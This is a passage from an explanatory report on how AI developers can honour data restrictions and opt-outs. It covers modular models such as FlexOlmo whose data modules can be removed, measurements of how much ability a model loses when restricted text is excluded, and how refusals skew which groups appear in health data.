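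The FTC seems to be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. In March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that people viewed such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he didn't rule them out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that didn't require anyone to delete anything. OkCupid had given users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy.

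The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company deleted the three million photographs, which it had received 12 years earlier. It told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted every model trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.

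## Can a model be built so that restricted data can be switched on and off?

Unlearning is difficult because ordinary training mixes everybody's data into the same weights. A developer can avoid the problem by giving each contributor's data its own part of the system from the start. Whoever runs the model can then leave out the parts that a particular user isn't allowed to use.

### Retrieval stores

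The simplest design is the searchable store from the first section, which keeps restricted text out of the weights and lets the operator delete it without retraining. *SILO Language Models* (2023) describes an early example. The developers trained SILO's weights on 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put riskier material, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate store. As the model writes, software finds passages in the store that resemble the text so far and shifts the model's prediction towards the words that followed those passages.

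*SILO Language Models* reports that a model trained only on low-risk text did much worse without the store on subjects that this text barely covered. Adding the store closed much, and sometimes all, of the gap with Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that training is probably still better for learning from a large amount of data or combining knowledge from several fields. A model couldn't read 100,000 of the hospital's notes each time it was asked which symptoms tend to precede heart failure.

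### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so removing it restores the original model. *AdapterSwap* (2024) trains a separate adapter for each category of restricted data and measures the effect in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On text from restricted websites, a Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 2.4 with the matching adapter and 15.2 with the best adapter available to a user who lacked permission.

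Tiwari and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they adapt from computer security and call non-interference. Let a be the set of datasets that a user may access, and let D and D′ be two training collections that are identical on those datasets but may differ everywhere else. Non-interference requires that

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every question x

where M_D(a, x) gives the probability of each possible answer from a system trained on D. In other words, someone could replace all the forbidden data, retrain the system, and the user's answers would have the same probabilities as before. This is close to exact unlearning, except that it applies to each user separately.

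With one adapter per dataset, ten contributors need ten adapters instead of up to 1,024 versions of the model. For each question, software picks a few relevant adapters and combines them. If that software were trained on all the data, its choices could reveal something about a forbidden dataset even when that dataset's adapter never ran. Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare the question only with datasets the user may access. They tested the method on two older models, GPT-2 and OPT. Compared with training on public data alone, perplexity improved by 38% on Reddit text and by 44–62% on code, while response time rose by at most 1.9%.

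### How FlexOlmo works

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses much larger modules, and data owners can train them without handing over their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the earlier text, and a feedforward network, which processes the result. A mixture of experts has several feedforward networks per layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together to save computing power. In FlexOlmo, each expert is a module that belongs to one data owner.

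1. The developer trains a public model, in this case one with seven billion weights, on a trillion tokens of web text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner places a second set of feedforward networks beside the public ones and trains only the new set, on its own data. Everything it inherited from the public model stays frozen.
3. The owner also produces a router embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what its data is about. It starts from the average of 1,000 sample documents and improves during training.
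4. The operator collects the modules and embeddings and puts them side by side in one model.

The modules are trained separately, but each is trained to work with the same public model, so they also work reasonably well with one another. In a smaller test, training them without this shared model lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

For each token, a layer of the combined model computes

y = Σ softmax(rᵢ · x) × Mᵢ(x), summed over the k modules with the highest scores

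Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, rᵢ is the router embedding of module i, and Mᵢ(x) is that module's output. The product rᵢ · x is the module's score, which is high when the token resembles the owner's data. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the layer multiplies each module's output by its weight and adds the results. The weights can change with every token and every layer, so a sentence about a hospital's budget might use both the news module and the maths module.

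Each owner's training compares its module only with the public one, so a hospital's module might also claim text that a university's module would handle better. To make the modules more selective, Shi and colleagues add a negative number bᵢ to each private module's score. Module i then beats the public module only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_public · x

To remove an owner's data, the operator deletes its module and its router embedding. No retraining is necessary.

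### What the modules added

Shi and colleagues built a full version with the public module and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. The model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token. They compared it with the public model and with Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier method in their tests, which combines the predictions of separately trained models.

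| Test | Public data only | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 31 tasks | 42.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 |

About half of the ten-point rise in the average comes from maths and code, which the public model could hardly do. The modules added less in areas where the public model was already good, such as news writing.

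A smaller test with four datasets compared FlexOlmo, which keeps the data separate, with an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly with no restrictions. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. The ordinary model scored 46.3 with the same computing power, which was enough for only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computing power and all the data. Keeping the data separate therefore didn't lower the score when computing power was fixed, but a developer with all the data and more computing power could do better by pooling it.

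When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of Ai2, the institute that led the project, said that owners could opt out "without any major damage at inference time", meaning when people use the model (Ai2, 2025). Such a small loss makes it easier for an operator to honour a withdrawal, but it also weakens the owner's bargaining position, because a threat to withdraw data matters less if the model works almost as well without it.

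### Does removing a module remove everything?

In FlexOlmo's basic version it does, because no other part of the model depends on the owner's data. But the answer is less clear for the version that averaged 52.4, which adds an optional step. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones, and uses it to pick the public documents that most resemble its own. The operator then tunes all the router embeddings together on the documents the owners picked. Without this step, the average was 51.3.

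Suppose the hospital withdraws after the tuning. The operator deletes the hospital's module and embedding, but the tuning also changed the other owners' embeddings. The hospital influenced those changes because its notes had helped select the public documents used in the tuning, and its module had competed with the others for tokens. The remaining router therefore differs slightly from the one the operator would have had without the hospital, so the system no longer meets the non-interference standard.

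The trace is probably tiny. The router holds about a million of the model's 37 billion weights, and the operator never tuned them on the notes themselves. An operator who wants the full guarantee can skip the tuning and lose about one point, or keep the untuned embeddings and repeat the tuning without the hospital. The tuning used 5 billion tokens, compared with 50 billion to train one module.

Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, accept less separation in exchange for better results. Their method chooses a more varied set of public stand-ins and ends by training the router and the modules together. On three sets of commonsense questions, a Llama model with eight billion weights averaged 81.6% with their method and 77.5% with FlexOlmo's. But the modules adjust to each other during the joint training, so deleting one no longer removes all of its owner's influence. To remove the rest,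 the operator would have to go back to the separate modules and repeat the joint training without that owner's module.

While a module is in use, it can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths data and had them continue each one ten times. They counted a document as recovered if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. FlexOlmo recovered 0.7% of the documents. The public model, which had never seen the maths data, recovered 0.1%, because some continuations are easy to guess. An ordinary model trained further on the maths data recovered 1.6%.

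A leak of 0.7% may be acceptable for maths pages, but not for patients' notes. For private data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one document can affect the weights. Tiwari and colleagues warn that this can make a model noticeably less accurate, especially when it must protect a large group of related documents together. The router embedding may also leak information. Jiang and colleagues point out that it exposes an average of the private data. That average might reveal a hospital's specialty but is unlikely to reveal a patient's diagnosis.

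### Successors in 2026

A full-size FlexOlmo module adds 4.3 billion weights, so a model with many owners soon becomes too big for most computers. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, replace most modules with compressed versions. They take the difference between a module's weights and the public model's, and approximate it with two thin matrices:

module weights ≈ public weights + B × A

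The width of these matrices, called the rank, determines how much detail the compressed module can keep. The best mixture used a rank of 2,048 for maths but only 1 for news. It had 10.75 billion weights and averaged 47.2 on six groups of general tests, while the version with full-size modules had 33.27 billion weights and averaged 45.5. The tests didn't include news writing, so it isn't clear how much information about news the tiny news module kept.

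Smaller modules would suit small contributors. The hospital in the first section had 100 million tokens of notes, about 1% as many as the smallest of FlexOlmo's seven closed datasets. However, Pirchert and colleagues compressed existing modules and didn't train small ones on small datasets.

FlexMoRE was built as part of Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open models for Danish. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), hospitals, universities and public bodies in Denmark often hold useful data that they can't share. The project's goal is to let people download only the modules they need and run them on their own machines.

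FlexOlmo's method covers pretraining, but a chatbot also needs post-training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing everything outside the modules no longer worked in post-training. A module for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and write tokens. The paper's method, BAR, therefore lets each owner's training change some shared layers, then averages the owners' versions of those layers.

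BAR scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything from an early checkpoint. Replacing the code module with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and hardly affected the other scores. But the averaged layers contain a contribution from every owner, so deleting a module leaves part of its owner's influence behind. The operator could fix this by saving each owner's version of those layers, recalculating the average without the departing owner's version, and retraining the router.

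Ai2 has also developed EMO, in which modules become specialised during training, so their subjects don't have to be defined in advance. This probably makes the modules less useful for enforcing restrictions, since one owner's data could influence several of them.

### Switching modules by user and purpose

With removable modules, an operator could enforce the hospital's ban on using its notes for insurance pricing. The hospital trains a module on the notes and gives it to an operator that runs the model on its own servers. Their contract lists the permitted uses, and the operator ties each customer's account to one use. When a doctor asks a question through a diagnosis tool, the operator's software includes the hospital's module. When an insurer's pricing system sends the same question, the software excludes the module before the router selects which modules to use, so the insurer still gets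 an answer, but it doesn't draw on the notes.

The insurer can't get around this by rewording the question, as it could with a trained refusal. The same switch could enforce a beneficiary restriction. The owners of the isiXhosa recordings, for instance, could make their module available only to African companies and to foreign companies that had paid the fee.

A company may find it simpler to keep one model and make its answers depend on who is asking. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trains a single model to take account of users' roles, which avoids maintaining many adapters. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) needs no training and steers the model's internal signals towards what the user is allowed to know. In both designs, the restricted data still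 influences weights that every user shares. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models may seem to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed rules. Such failures may be tolerable inside a company that wants to avoid accidental disclosure, but a contributor who expects people to try to get around the limits needs stronger protection.

### What the switch can't control

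The operator switches modules on and off for each customer, and the hospital can't see which ones are on. Because the hospital trains its own module, it could plant a string for the module to memorise, then test whether an insurer's chatbot completes it. To check an internal pricing system, the hospital would still need an audit clause.

Even an honest operator knows only which account sent a question. A doctor whose employer also sells insurance could ask for a risk estimate and pass it on to the pricing department.

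Permitted users could also copy the module's abilities by collecting enough answers while it is on and training another model on them. That model would have no switch. FlexOlmo was itself trained partly on another model's output. For the Reddit dataset, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn posts into quiz questions, because these made better training data than the posts. If a Reddit user later deleted a post, the questions based on it would remain.

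The operator also can't switch modules off once people have downloaded them. Ai2 published most of FlexOlmo's modules, so anyone can run them for any purpose. The Danish plan to let people run modules at home would have the same effect. It would make the models easier to use, and owners could still choose whether to contribute, but they couldn't control what people do with their modules afterwards.

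A whole module can be withdrawn, but one person's data within it cannot be switched off separately. If a patient withdraws, the hospital has to retrain its module without her notes or try to remove their influence from the existing one. The public model that everybody shares cannot be switched off, so a newspaper that removes its module may still have articles in the web text used to train the public model.

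The tests were easier than real cases would be. Shi and colleagues used public collections as substitutes for real owners' confidential data. They used a classifier to separate news and creative writing from the rest of a web crawl, so each dataset had a clear subject and none overlapped. A router would find it much harder to tell two hospitals' notes apart. If both hospitals had treated the same patient, removing one hospital's module would leave what the other module had learned about her.

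FlexOlmo is also small. Its public model was trained on a trillion tokens, compared with about 22 trillion for some of the K2-Horizon models. Shi and colleagues also tried the method on a stronger model trained on four trillion. With added maths and code modules, it averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a conventional model trained with the same computing power, but it needed 2.5 times as much computing power to run. More modules don't always help. When Pirchert and colleagues ran all seven available full-size modules on every token, the average fell to 41.3, from 45.5 with four. A model with thousands of owners would need a router that can pick the right few modules, and neither team tested more than eight.

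## How much ability does a model lose when restricted data is left out?

The surest way to respect a refusal is to leave the data out before training starts. To find out what this costs, researchers can train two models in the same way, one with the restricted data and one without it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the difference in performance the data compliance gap:

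gap = score with all the data − score with only the data whose owners have not opted out

A positive gap means respecting the opt-outs made the model worse. The gap for a given dataset depends on which skill the test measures, how big the model is and how long it trains.

### A test with websites that opted out

Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They removed pages from sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, barred crawlers on a list that included those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This filter was stricter than the rules in force when the pages were collected, because many of these sites had allowed crawling then. It removed 8% of the tokens.

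They then trained two identical models with 1.5 billion weights, one on 100 billion tokens from the full collection and the other on 100 billion tokens from the reduced collection. For a third model, they also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, to simulate the whole news industry opting out.

| Test | All data | Opt-outs respected | News also removed | Guessing |
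|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 | |
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 25 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 50 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 25 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 50 |

The average gap was −0.3 points, so the model that respected the opt-outs did slightly better. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, and without that benchmark the same model would be 0.3 points behind, at 41.1 against 41.4. Neither difference means much, because each column comes from a single training run, and two runs on identical data would give slightly different scores. The 42.6 in the third column is also a little uncertain, since the ten separate scores average nearly 42.8.

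A bigger problem is that the models barely beat guessing on some tests. On CommonsenseQA, which has five possible answers to each question, all three got about one in five right. If a model can't do a task when trained on all the data, its score can't fall much when some of the data is removed. Tests the models could partly do, such as ARC-Easy and PIQA, give better evidence, and there removing the data lowered scores by a point or less. For small models, then, obeying robots.txt seems to have reduced ability very little in early 2025.

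### What the average missed

The losses showed up on narrower tests. On Pinocchio, a collection of questions sorted by type of fact, the model that respected opt-outs did noticeably worse with facts that usually appear in tables, lists or databases, and was more easily misled by deliberately altered claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured material, while newspapers help a model resist false claims.

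The researchers also tried a method that takes less computation. They took a model trained only on permitted pages and added the restricted pages from one field during the last stretch of training. Only medicine showed a consistent effect. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding pages from sites such as WebMD, BioMed Central and JAMA Network raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the first score fell by 0.4 points and the second rose by 0.6, which could easily be chance.

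Adding back restricted news and science pages made no clear difference to test scores in those subjects. Medicine may stand out partly because the restricted medical sites held more text, about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science. The science test was also poorly suited to detecting a difference, since it mostly tested recall of facts and the models already got around nine in ten answers right.

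News raises a similar difficulty. Fan and colleagues had a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. The model trained on all the data answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without opted-out data answered 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% correctly without being shown the articles. A large model can evidently learn most of this material from somewhere, so a test on small models can't show how much of it a large one would lose.

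Fan and colleagues also didn't test how well models write news articles, the skill newspapers most obviously help with. Removing FlexOlmo's news module mainly hurt its news writing.

### Republished copies

Removing more than a thousand news publishers had so little effect partly because their articles were still in the collection. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of it for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from three sites that had opted out.

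| Documents sharing a 50-word run with | All data | Opt-outs respected |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Respecting the opt-outs reduced the share of documents that matched the *New York Times* by only a quarter. One remaining match came from a small website with no crawler restrictions, where somebody had copied a *Times* report on a quantum computing laboratory. Another came from a site that had quoted a long passage from an opinion piece about conservation.

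The matches with Medical Xpress arose for a different reason, because it often republishes press releases and agency reports that also reach the collection from other sites. In one case, both Medical Xpress and an Australian health site had published Stanford's announcement of a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome. Medical Xpress could refuse crawlers on its own site, but it could not remove the announcement from others. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly quotations from elsewhere, including Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

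Facts spread more easily than wording. If a newspaper reports an election result, hundreds of other pages will mention the winner without copying a sentence from the article. This probably explains why the model trained without news sites did no worse on Pinocchio's questions about politics and about facts that change over time.

This is good news for the developer, who can comply without the model losing much ability, but not for a newspaper that wants its reporting kept out of a model. The experiment measured how much ability a model loses when its developer obeys robots.txt. A rule that also required developers to find and delete every copy would remove more text, and the model would probably lose more ability.

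### Protected books and newspapers in Norwegian

A developer training a model in English can usually replace a restricted page with another on the same subject, but this is harder in Norwegian. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers trained on their material, and the culture ministry told the National Library to find out what difference the material made. The library was unusually well placed to do this because it had digitised almost every book in Norwegian and around 85% of the newspapers, and the rights holders agreed to the experiment.

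*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) describes 17 models that de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained for the Mímir project, each with seven billion weights. The "base" model learned from 40 billion words of web pages, code, government reports, and books and newspapers that the team could use more freely. The "extended" model learned from 82 billion words, including 27 billion from protected books and newspapers. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its data about three times and the extended model about twice.

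Nine more models started from the finished base model and trained for another 10,000 steps, each on a different selection of protected text. The team tested all the models on 28 tasks, grouped the tasks into nine skills, and added up the scores.

| Model | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 414.0 | |
| Extended | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Base, then nonfiction books | 427.4 | +3.2% |
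| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |

A gain of 6.7% is about three points per skill, on a scale of 0 to 100. Not all of the gain came from protected text, because the extended collection also contains about 15 billion more words of web pages, code and other unprotected material, which the team added to keep the same balance of languages. The newspaper model also had the advantage of training for 10,000 more steps than the base model. But the fiction model got the same extra steps and still did worse than the base model, so extra training can't be the whole explanation.

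Training on newspapers mostly improved the model's Norwegian. Its score for grammar, idioms and punctuation rose from 38.3 to 58.2, and its translation score rose from 41.6 to 52.9. These two increases add up to more than the total gain because the scores for summarising, reading comprehension, common sense, and fairness and truthfulness all fell. The score for world knowledge barely changed, from 41.1 to 41.6. This breakdown fits the English results better than the headline figures do. In both languages, newspapers added few facts that a model couldn't learn elsewhere, but in Norwegian they also supplied a lot of well-edited prose, which the base collection seems to have lacked.

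The model trained on fiction scored worst overall, but none of the 28 tasks asked for a story. Its writing was the most varied, scoring 64.3 for variety and readability compared with 59.7 for the base model. If Norway paid authors according to the overall totals, newspapers would do well and novelists would get nothing, even from a company that sells a tool for writing novels. De la Rosa and colleagues call for better tests of what fiction contributes.

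### When the starting model has already read similar text

The gain shrank to 0.6% when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. The model scored 480.3 after further training on the base collection and 483.0 with the extended collection. Both scores were far higher than those of any model the team trained from scratch on Norwegian data.

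De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model improves less and less as it is trained on more text. Mistral had already learned a great deal before training on any of the library's books, so it had less left to learn from them.

The second is that Mistral may already have trained on similar material, perhaps including some of the same books and newspapers. Its developer never published a list of the training data, so nobody outside the company can check. If this is right, the experiment compared a model trained on protected text with one trained on even more of it, and the result doesn't show whether a developer can do without such text.

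The two explanations lead to opposite advice on payment. If the first is right, the books have little value to anyone who starts from a good model, but if the second is right, they are valuable and somebody else has already used them without paying. The team acknowledges that it should have started from a model with published training data, such as OLMo. A developer who wanted to respect every restriction would have to start from such a model, or train from scratch and accept the lower score.

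The extended model's lead over the base model also shrank, from 6.7% to 2.9%, after the team trained the models to follow instructions using nearly 5,000 hand-written examples. When the team had to remove some newspaper text because of the licence dispute and retrain, the new models performed about as well as the old ones, so removing a small part of the newspapers apparently matters much less than leaving out most of them.

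### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer who respects opt-outs can still use every page whose owner has said nothing. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter and includes only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has licensed to everyone for any purpose. This excludes anything under non-commercial terms, so the isiXhosa recordings under the Esethu licence would not qualify. It also excludes text written by language models, since it isn't clear who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

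The Common Pile has 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, Wikipedia, and books published before 1929. Its creators first compared it with other collections by training a small model on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8 on seven tests. Models trained on three earlier collections of open text averaged between 36.2 and 37.6, and the model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7.

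Nearly all of that shortfall was in everyday knowledge. The two models were level on school science and general knowledge, but on HellaSwag, which asks how an ordinary situation is likely to continue, the Common Pile model scored 39.9 and the FineWeb model 48.2. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend on text about hobbies and sports, and on personal blogs and tutorials. People rarely put an open licence on a blog post about fixing a bicycle. They also rarely opt out of crawling, which may be why this kind of knowledge was not lost in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where the share of personal blogs rose.

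The team then trained two larger models, both called Comma, with seven billion weights.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | LLaMA, 1 trillion | Comma, 2 trillion | Llama 2, 2 trillion | Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
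| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |

Comma did slightly better on average than Meta's models of the same size and training length, which Meta trained on unlicensed text. Its strengths are what one would expect from training on code and research papers, and its weaknesses are the same as in the smaller test. But Meta released those models in 2023. Qwen3, a Chinese model of similar size that Comma's developers include for reference, was far ahead in 2025, after training on 18 times as much text as Comma did in its longer run.

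Comma's developers would struggle to train a model on 22 trillion tokens, as was done for some K2-Horizon models, because they would run out of text. Their collection, the Common Pile, has about 460 billion tokens after filtering. To reach one trillion, they repeated many sources six times, and for two trillion they went through the whole mixture twice. Reaching 22 trillion would mean going through the collection nearly 50 times, and a model learns less from each repetition than from the one before. The supply is growing, though, as about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

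Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that TinyComma, a smaller model trained only on the Common Pile, beats other open models of its size but trails models trained on unlicensed text. In a controlled comparison of models with up to 1.7 billion weights, *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that models trained on Comma's dataset did worse at every size than those trained on any of the well-curated collections of mixed or unknown licence.

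A third open collection, *MixtureVitae* (2025), did better in that comparison. It combines permissively licensed and public-domain text with a lot of model-written material, such as worked reasoning and conversations. Its average came close to that of FineWeb-Edu, but almost entirely because of two tests on which training on questions and answers helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. *MixtureVitae* describes the models that wrote this text as permissive, but a model can have a permissive licence even if its developer trained it on restricted text, so some of that text may be coming back in through models that imitate it.

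### Apertus and the question of scale

All of these experiments are small by current standards. The largest model whose developers respected opt-outs throughout is Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. In 2025, its first version had up to 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus* reports that applying newer opt-outs to old crawls removed more text in English than in the other languages.

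*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, trained further on text, images and sound. Before post-training, the models compare with others of similar size as follows.

| Average score | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion weights | OLMo 3, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 43.5 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning, maths and code | 53.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 | 71.9 |
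| Tests in many languages | 49.5 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 |

The smaller Apertus scores about the same as OLMo 3, whose training data is also public, on knowledge. It does better than Qwen3.5 in the multilingual tests but is far behind it in knowledge and maths. The larger Apertus does less well for its size. With 70 billion weights, it scored 47.3 on factual knowledge, behind an OLMo model with 32 billion (51.5) and a Qwen model with 27 billion (67.7).

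These differences can't be attributed to opt-outs alone, because the developers also used different data, methods and amounts of computing power. Xu and colleagues think they trained the larger model with too small a step size from the beginning, and they cut its latest training short to free computers for their next project. Measuring the effect of the opt-outs would require a second Apertus, trained in the same way but with the excluded sites put back, and the team didn't train one. Apertus does show that a developer can respect opt-outs across 15 trillion tokens and still produce a useful model.

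In the work on images, the amount of data lost depended heavily on how the team treated sites whose wishes were unknown. Excluding only sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with pictures. Keeping only sites that appeared in the team's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

### Why the cost varies

These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of removing a text depends on what else the model can learn from. An English news story has copies, and other sites report the same events, so removing the original changes very little. There are fewer substitutes for Norwegian newspapers as examples of good Norwegian, although a model that has already learned a lot from English loses less without them. Specialist medical writing falls somewhere in between. Popular health sites repeat much of the same information, but few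 other pages cover the details of a particular trial.

Licensing matters mainly because it determines how much text is left to train on. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* concludes that licensing status alone does not predict how well a model performs, and that the mixture, filtering and amount of data also matter. A fine-tuning experiment in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) is consistent with this. Using only the permissively licensed articles removed 46% of the training set, and accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.1. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing those particular articles from the effect of having fewer articles.

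The supply of open text also varies by language. *The German Commons* (2025) gathered 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about a third of the English text left in the Common Pile after filtering. Most languages have much less open text than German, so a rule that lowers an English model's scores by a few points could make it impossible to train a good model from scratch in one of those languages.

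As more owners refuse, each further refusal probably reduces the model's ability more. Suppose twenty sites explain the same rare disease. The model loses almost nothing when the first site refuses, since the other nineteen cover the same ground. But when the last one refuses, the model loses everything it could have learned about the disease. Fan and colleagues suspect that small publishers who still allowed crawling were making up for the large ones who had stopped. Their result therefore describes January 2025, and it could change if the small publishers also refuse.

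The gap could be wider or narrower for larger models. They memorize more of their training text, so they could lose more when a source is left out. But they also train on far more text, which gives them more chances to learn the same facts from other sources. In Fan and colleagues' longer runs, the differences on Pinocchio shrank, while the benefit of medical pages on the separate medical tests grew.

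Nobody has republished the notes from the hospital in the first section, and medical articles don't describe diseases the way a doctor does when writing about one patient over ten years. A developer training a model to predict what will happen to such patients can't make up for the missing notes with another web crawl, though it could ask a different hospital for its notes.

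## Who refuses, and which people, languages and subjects go missing?

A developer who can't get one hospital's notes can ask another hospital, but this only helps if the two treat similar patients. Refusals can also skew the notes within one hospital. If some groups of patients refuse more often than others, the remaining notes describe a different population from the one the hospital treats.

### How refusal changes a group's share

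Let sᵢ be group i's share of the data before anyone refuses, and aᵢ its acceptance rate, the proportion of its data that contributors allow a developer to use. Then

new share of group i = sᵢaᵢ / (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ)

Suppose patients who speak a local dialect supply 20% of the hospital's notes. Half of them refuse, while a tenth of the other patients refuse. The dialect speakers' share falls to

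(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 12%

If everyone had refused at the same rate, the shares would have stayed the same, however many notes the hospital lost.

A developer can restore the old share by reweighting, or counting some documents more heavily than others. Here each remaining note from a dialect speaker would count 1.8 times as much as any other note (0.9 divided by 0.5). In practice, the model might train on those notes nine times for every five times it trains on the rest.

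Reweighting doesn't bring back what the refusers would have contributed. Suppose half of the dialect speakers distrust doctors, and 80% of them refuse, compared with 20% of the others. Distrustful patients then supply only a fifth of the group's remaining notes, down from half. Counting each of those notes 1.8 times brings the dialect back to 20% of the data, but distrustful patients still supply only a fifth of the dialect's share.

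The developer could correct for distrust too if the notes recorded it, but hospitals seldom know why a patient refused. The reason may also be connected to what is in the record. *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* gives the example of people who fear that a leak would expose them to deportation. According to *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, Rothstein and Shoben argue that the bias from refusals is overestimated and that statistical techniques can correct it, a claim that others question. The techniques work if the people who agreed resemble the refusers they stand in for, which nobody can check without the refusers' data. If a whole group refuses, weighting cannot help because the data include nobody from that group.

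### Opt-in and opt-out in health research

Health records provide the best evidence on who refuses, because a hospital has a list of its patients and can compare those who agree with those who don't. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to research on existing records. Only one directly compared opt-in with opt-out. In that study, researchers in South Australia wrote to mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. They randomly assigned the mothers to two groups: 564 had to reply if they agreed, and 565 had to reply if they objected. The researchers could use the records of 21% of the first group's children and 95.6% of the second's. Most mothers in both groups didn't reply.

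Under opt-in, mothers with a university degree were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school at about 16. Under opt-out, education and income made no significant difference. Only 25 mothers objected, too few to detect anything but a large difference, but also too few to distort the data much. Even if all 25 had come from a group that made up 20% of the mothers, that group's share would have fallen only to about 16%.

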